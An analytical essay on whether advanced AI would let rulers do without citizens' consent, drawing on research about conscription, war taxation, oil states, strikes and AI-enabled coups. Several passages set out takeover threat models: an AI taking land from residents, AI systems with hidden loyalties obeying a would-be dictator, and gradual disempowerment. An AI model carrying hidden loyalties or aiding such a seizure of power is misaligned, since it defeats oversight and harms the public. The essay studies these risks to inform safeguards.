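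A solar farm or data centre could easily earn more than the taxes from poor, thinly settled land. If 40 people live on a square kilometre and each pays $100 a year, the land yields $4,000 in tax. But machines need far less space than farmers do, and an AI with access to empty land has no reason to pay for removing residents. The risk of removal is greatest where machines need what settled places already have, such as river water, roads and a power grid.

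Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and argues that it would have little reason to steal from them. It might still harm them by accident, for example through pollution, but they could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more for worse harms. However, they would need something to pay with. An AI that needs nothing from them would not want their work, and it could take their land if it wanted it.

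According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. If the AI can replace its subjects, the last condition is no longer necessary, because a patient AI could also produce this outcome if its machines earn more from the land than people pay in tax. Leaving would help people less, because rival AIs would have little reason to compete for people whose work they did not need, and threatening to stop working would have no effect. People would then depend on being able to punish the AI or make $F$ too high, and both depend on how well they can resist rather than how much they produce.

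## Whether rulers would still need consent

For centuries, European subjects could resist their rulers by withholding soldiers, taxes and loans, and Tilly thought this won them rights and assemblies. A ruler whose machines fight, work and keep records would need less from the public and might concede less in return. How much less the ruler would concede depends on whether rulers' need for people produced those earlier concessions, and on which people machines can replace.

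### Votes for conscripts

If governments trade rights for military service, they should widen the vote most often when they are sending conscripts to war. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), using yearly records for many countries since 1817. They left out every year in which all men in a country could already vote. In the remaining 1,371 country-years, governments extended the vote to more classes of men 47 times. They estimated the chance of an extension in any one year, allowing for income, growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil or minerals.

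| Yearly chance of an extension | In peacetime | In wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

These figures imply that a country with conscription had a 40 per cent chance of an extension over a four-year war and a 9 per cent chance over four years of peace. Conscription made little difference in peacetime, when soldiers were at little risk of dying.

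Governments might have made this concession to compensate men for military service or because they feared armed men. If fear was the reason, conscription should also have led to wider democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when the soldiers came home. Ingesson and colleagues found no such effect, so they favour the compensation explanation. Conscription also had no effect on reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom armies rarely conscripted. This makes it less likely that a general trend towards reform explains the result.

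With only 47 extensions, the wartime estimate must rest on few cases. The vote also gave people only limited power. Bismarck gave it to all men in the new German Empire in 1871, but the parliament they elected could not dismiss him. Fear of revolution may also have mattered more than this study suggests. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments extended the vote when revolutions nearby made one at home look more likely. They also found some evidence that war led to reform.

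AI could weaken both motives. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that mass armies fight well only if conscripts are willing to make an effort, which gives rulers a reason to offer them a stake in the country. Rulers would not have to offer robots such a stake, and could also use them to put down a revolution more easily.

### Taxing the rich to match the sacrifice

Mass armies also changed who paid taxes. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) collects the top income tax rates of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Mobilising for a mass war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote did not raise it. In Britain between 1913 and 1918, the tax burden rose from 5.4 to 9.9 per cent on an income of £100 and from 8.4 to 50.6 per cent on one of £50,000. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription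 in May and introduced an income tax bill in July, amid demands that it conscript wealth as well as men.

Scheve and Stasavage conclude that voters saw high taxes on the rich as compensation for unequal sacrifice. But those taxes may also have depended on elections. In one version of their analysis, war mobilisation added about 24 percentage points to the top rate in countries with competitive elections and about 1 point elsewhere. In another version, the gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

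Wars also leave debts, and governments may have taxed the rich simply because the rich had the money. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) separated the effect of deaths from that of debt by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same war debt. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers killed in the First World War to parliamentary constituencies. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from high-loss constituencies were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too.

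Ordinary soldiers had this leverage only for a limited period. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways let governments supply armies of up to a tenth of the population, and armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war. They shrank after about 1970, as missiles allowed precise strikes from a distance, although the evidence that missiles caused the decline is weaker.

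Democracy nevertheless spread in the decades after 1976, according to data in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014). Governments that needed fewer soldiers did not generally take the vote away, perhaps because they still needed workers, taxpayers and officials. AI could reduce their need for all of these at once.

### Losing several kinds of leverage together

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence states by voting and protesting, and also by doing work that states need to function. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. If AI systems produced most of the tax revenue, policed the streets and drafted the laws, governments would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.

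Rulers could stop needing consent without anyone planning it. A government might automate its offices because AI is cheaper, and its army because a rival has done so. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI advice that neither they nor the voters could properly check. Better surveillance would make protests harder to organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and government to reinforce one another, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

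Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. They do not fight and most no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and that nobody has seen a modern state without this dependence. That makes the argument hard to test. The nearest comparison is the rentier state, which depends little on its taxpayers.

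### What oil money did to accountability

Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for resource wealth to do so. Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data and found that between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it.

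They attribute this to a change in who collected the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, which gave rulers income they could use to keep taxes low and fund patronage.

The effect also seems to weaken when the oil runs down. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many places anyway, but after 15 years these countries had gained about 9 points more on a 100-point scale than the other oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests and electoral competition increased. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about claiming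 that the decline in oil caused these changes, though the timing is consistent with that explanation.

Most of this evidence comes from dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so it is less useful for judging whether new income would ruin an established democracy. Norway had a democratic government and a working tax system long before it found oil. In Botswana, which has depended largely on diamond income, the ruling party lost an election in 2024 after 58 years in power and left office peacefully. Rich democracies that adopt AI would start out more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

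Many governments might not receive the AI income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Automation raises output but moves income from wages to capital, and in the main scenario further automation of public services strains the budgets of all but two member states. If foreigners own the new capital, much of the income escapes tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) explains that AI is harder to tax than robots because a robot is located in a particular country, while a multinational can charge its local branch a licence fee for AI and book the profit abroad. Countries that lose AI income this way would resemble oil producers before the 1970s. Their governments would still depend on domestic taxpayers, who might have less income to tax.

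*Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose interest in their citizens. The tax would help with the shortfall, but a state that relied on it would be closer to a rentier state. The paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two. Saudi Arabia's rulers have spent generously on their citizens while giving them very little say in government, and a government rich from AI could do the same.

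### Replacing people who can refuse

A ruler with plenty of money still needs people to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. Today, a leader who wants to seize power illegally has to persuade soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to interfere. If AI systems loyal to the leader did the work of these soldiers and officials, the leader would not need their cooperation. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

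Such loyalty could come about without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurries to buy military robots during a crisis. Developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Forethought also worries that the head of an AI company could order hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and that those systems could pass them on to their successors. All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, which Ukraine's robots are far from able to do.

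Human soldiers have been an unreliable safeguard against coups. Conscripts helped defeat a revolt by French officers against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but others took part in Chile's 1973 coup. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups than those with professional ones. They suggest that officers' attitudes matter more, because soldiers in a well-run army find it hard to coordinate a refusal. Their study compared two kinds of human army, so it doesn't show how often coups would succeed if no soldier could refuse.

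AI systems could refuse too, if their developers trained them to. Forethought recommends several safeguards along these lines:

- Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup.
- Independent teams should examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, with security that even senior executives can't bypass.
- Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.
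- Developers should share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access.

Thousands of copies of one model would probably respond to an order in the same way. If the training worked, none would take part in a coup, which no conscript army could guarantee, but if someone changed the training, all of them might. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove, such as contract terms that the supplier enforces through its software. Such terms would give a private company a veto over part of a government's armed forces.

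### The firms that build the machines

In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) expects this kind of veto to change who has power over governments. Citizens once had leverage because they made up the armies and could dodge the draft, desert or mutiny. As machines take over the fighting, he argues, that leverage passes to the firms that design and maintain them. He cites Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, after its employees protested, and Elon Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use Starlink in waters near Crimea. He also cites the war on Iran, during which SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for the links that controlled American drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

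The longest dispute involves Anthropic, which resisted some military uses of its model Claude, including in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under the ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company by telling military contractors to avoid unrelated business with it.

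In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court does not hear appeals from California, so its decision did not overturn the earlier one. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about making disputes public.

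The case supports only part of Severini's argument. He notes that the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran, so it evidently found the model hard to give up. But the government could threaten much of Anthropic's other business. Each side had leverage over the other without having to ask the public for anything.

Rulers can't fight well without these firms, much as rulers in early modern Europe depended on armed magnates to fight. But magnates could defend themselves with soldiers and fortresses, which AI companies can't. The companies are closer to the financiers who lent to the French Crown and could refuse the next loan, except that they may also be able to switch off what they have already supplied.

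Governments are handling these firms much as kings handled magnates. They buy cooperation with contracts such as Maven, which grew from a $70 million project into a $1.5 billion programme. They also punish firms that refuse and encourage their rivals. A foreign customer has fewer options. Ukraine, for example, could not blacklist Starlink without harming its own army.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic worst case in which leading AI companies join the security state as public-private partnerships and can cripple whole countries by cutting off their access to AI. Elites then have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income, because neither production nor military strength depends on the population. This would be worse for ordinary people than a rivalry between firms and the state, because a quarrel among the powerful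 can give others a chance to press their own demands, as it did under Charles I.

### Nationalising the firms

A government could try to end its dependence on an AI company by taking it over. Severini thinks this would fail because the company's value lies in its ability to keep innovating, and many of its staff would leave for a competitor. The seized model would still work, but it could be out of date within a year, which is a serious problem for a government in a close race.

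The oil nationalisations suggest that governments can sometimes overcome this problem. Oil companies also relied on scarce expertise, and governments still took over the industry and collected the profits. The comparison is imperfect because AI changes faster than oil drilling. But Severini's objection will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a government that seized the computers would depend less on the people who left.

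The more worrying lesson from oil is that it began to help dictators stay in power after the profits passed from companies to governments. A government that owned the leading AI company would control the machines and the income from them, and no outside supplier could refuse an order. Forethought advises against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A government worried about suppliers could instead buy from several and insist on the right to keep running what it has bought. This would protect it from a sudden shutdown and leave some power outside the government.

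### Who could still stop work

Strikes work when the people who stop working are hard to replace. In May 1974, electricity workers in Northern Ireland joined a strike against the region's new power-sharing government, which collapsed within two weeks. Britain had thousands of soldiers there, but they could not run the power stations. In 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut production by more than half and helped bring down the Shah. His oil income had made him less dependent on taxpayers, but he still needed the people who pumped the oil. In 1981, by contrast, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept many flights going with supervisors and military staff.

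AI would change which workers are in the controllers' position.

| Group | What AI could take over | What the group could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and clerks | Much of the paperwork | Inspections, hearings and door-to-door tax collection |
| AI engineers | A growing share of coding and research | Access to systems, and repairs after a failure |
| Power workers and electricians | Monitoring and planning | Electricity for data centres, factories and charging stations |
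| Miners | Some drilling and haulage | Metals for chips, motors and batteries |
| Police and soldiers | Surveillance and some guard duty | Arrests, searches and patrols |

Clerks would probably lose leverage first. Electricity workers might gain some, because a government that relies on AI has more to lose in a blackout. Miners' leverage is harder to judge because most of them live in other countries, where the ruler can't force them to work but may be able to buy minerals elsewhere. Small groups with rare skills are easier to pay off than a whole population, so they might win high wages for themselves and nothing for anyone else. European officers and financiers often made such bargains.

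Forethought expects that strikes could eventually stop working altogether. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, a figure that might fall below $1 with mass production. These costs will matter only once robots can do an electrician's or a miner's whole job, and the first robots that can will need people to maintain them.

Sabotage requires fewer people than a strike and works even if the ruler doesn't need their labor, but it is a weaker bargaining tool. A union can offer to return to work in exchange for a concession, while scattered saboteurs have no one who can promise that the damage will stop. Attacks may also frighten the public into accepting harsher rule.

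### What consent is worth to a ruler with machines

Most people pay taxes and obey laws without a guard beside them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Levi's argument that even basic government depends on this willingness. A simple model shows how machines might change its value. Suppose each person owes tax $t$, a share $c$ of them comply willingly, and each of the others costs the ruler $e$ to find, guard against and clean up after. If everyone pays in the end, the ruler's surplus per person is

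$$t - (1-c)\,e$$

A purely self-interested ruler would therefore give up at most $e\,\Delta c$ per person to raise willing compliance by $\Delta c$. The table uses invented numbers, with $t = 100$.

| Share who comply willingly | Human enforcement ($e = 200$) | Cheap machines ($e = 100$) | Machines, but costly sabotage ($e = 250$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| 70% | 40 | 70 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | −25 |

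With human enforcement, raising compliance from 50 to 90 per cent is worth 80 per person to the ruler. Machines that halve the cost of enforcement reduce that to 40, so the ruler would still gain from consent, though they would concede less to get it. But if the machines depend on power lines and data centres that angry people can damage, the same rise in compliance is worth 100, and the ruler needs consent more than with human enforcement.

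*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on an online forum, argues that states may become able to produce weapons without popular support, and that robots will follow orders human soldiers would refuse. One commenter objects that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the people living there. Another asks why democracy did not follow when pikes and guns defeated armoured knights around 1500. These are opinions rather than research, but the second reply identifies a gap in any theory that explains democracy by weapons alone. Like the earlier comparison between taxing residents and replacing them, the first reply implies that consent matters most to a ruler who wants people to stay and work.

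Workers, soldiers and officials can bargain now for legal limits on how a government uses AI, because they can still refuse to cooperate. A ruler who expects enforcement to get cheaper has reason to delay an agreement, or to agree now and repeal the limits later. The limits would be harder to repeal if they kept control of the AI systems divided among several people and institutions, because each holder would lose power if one person took over.
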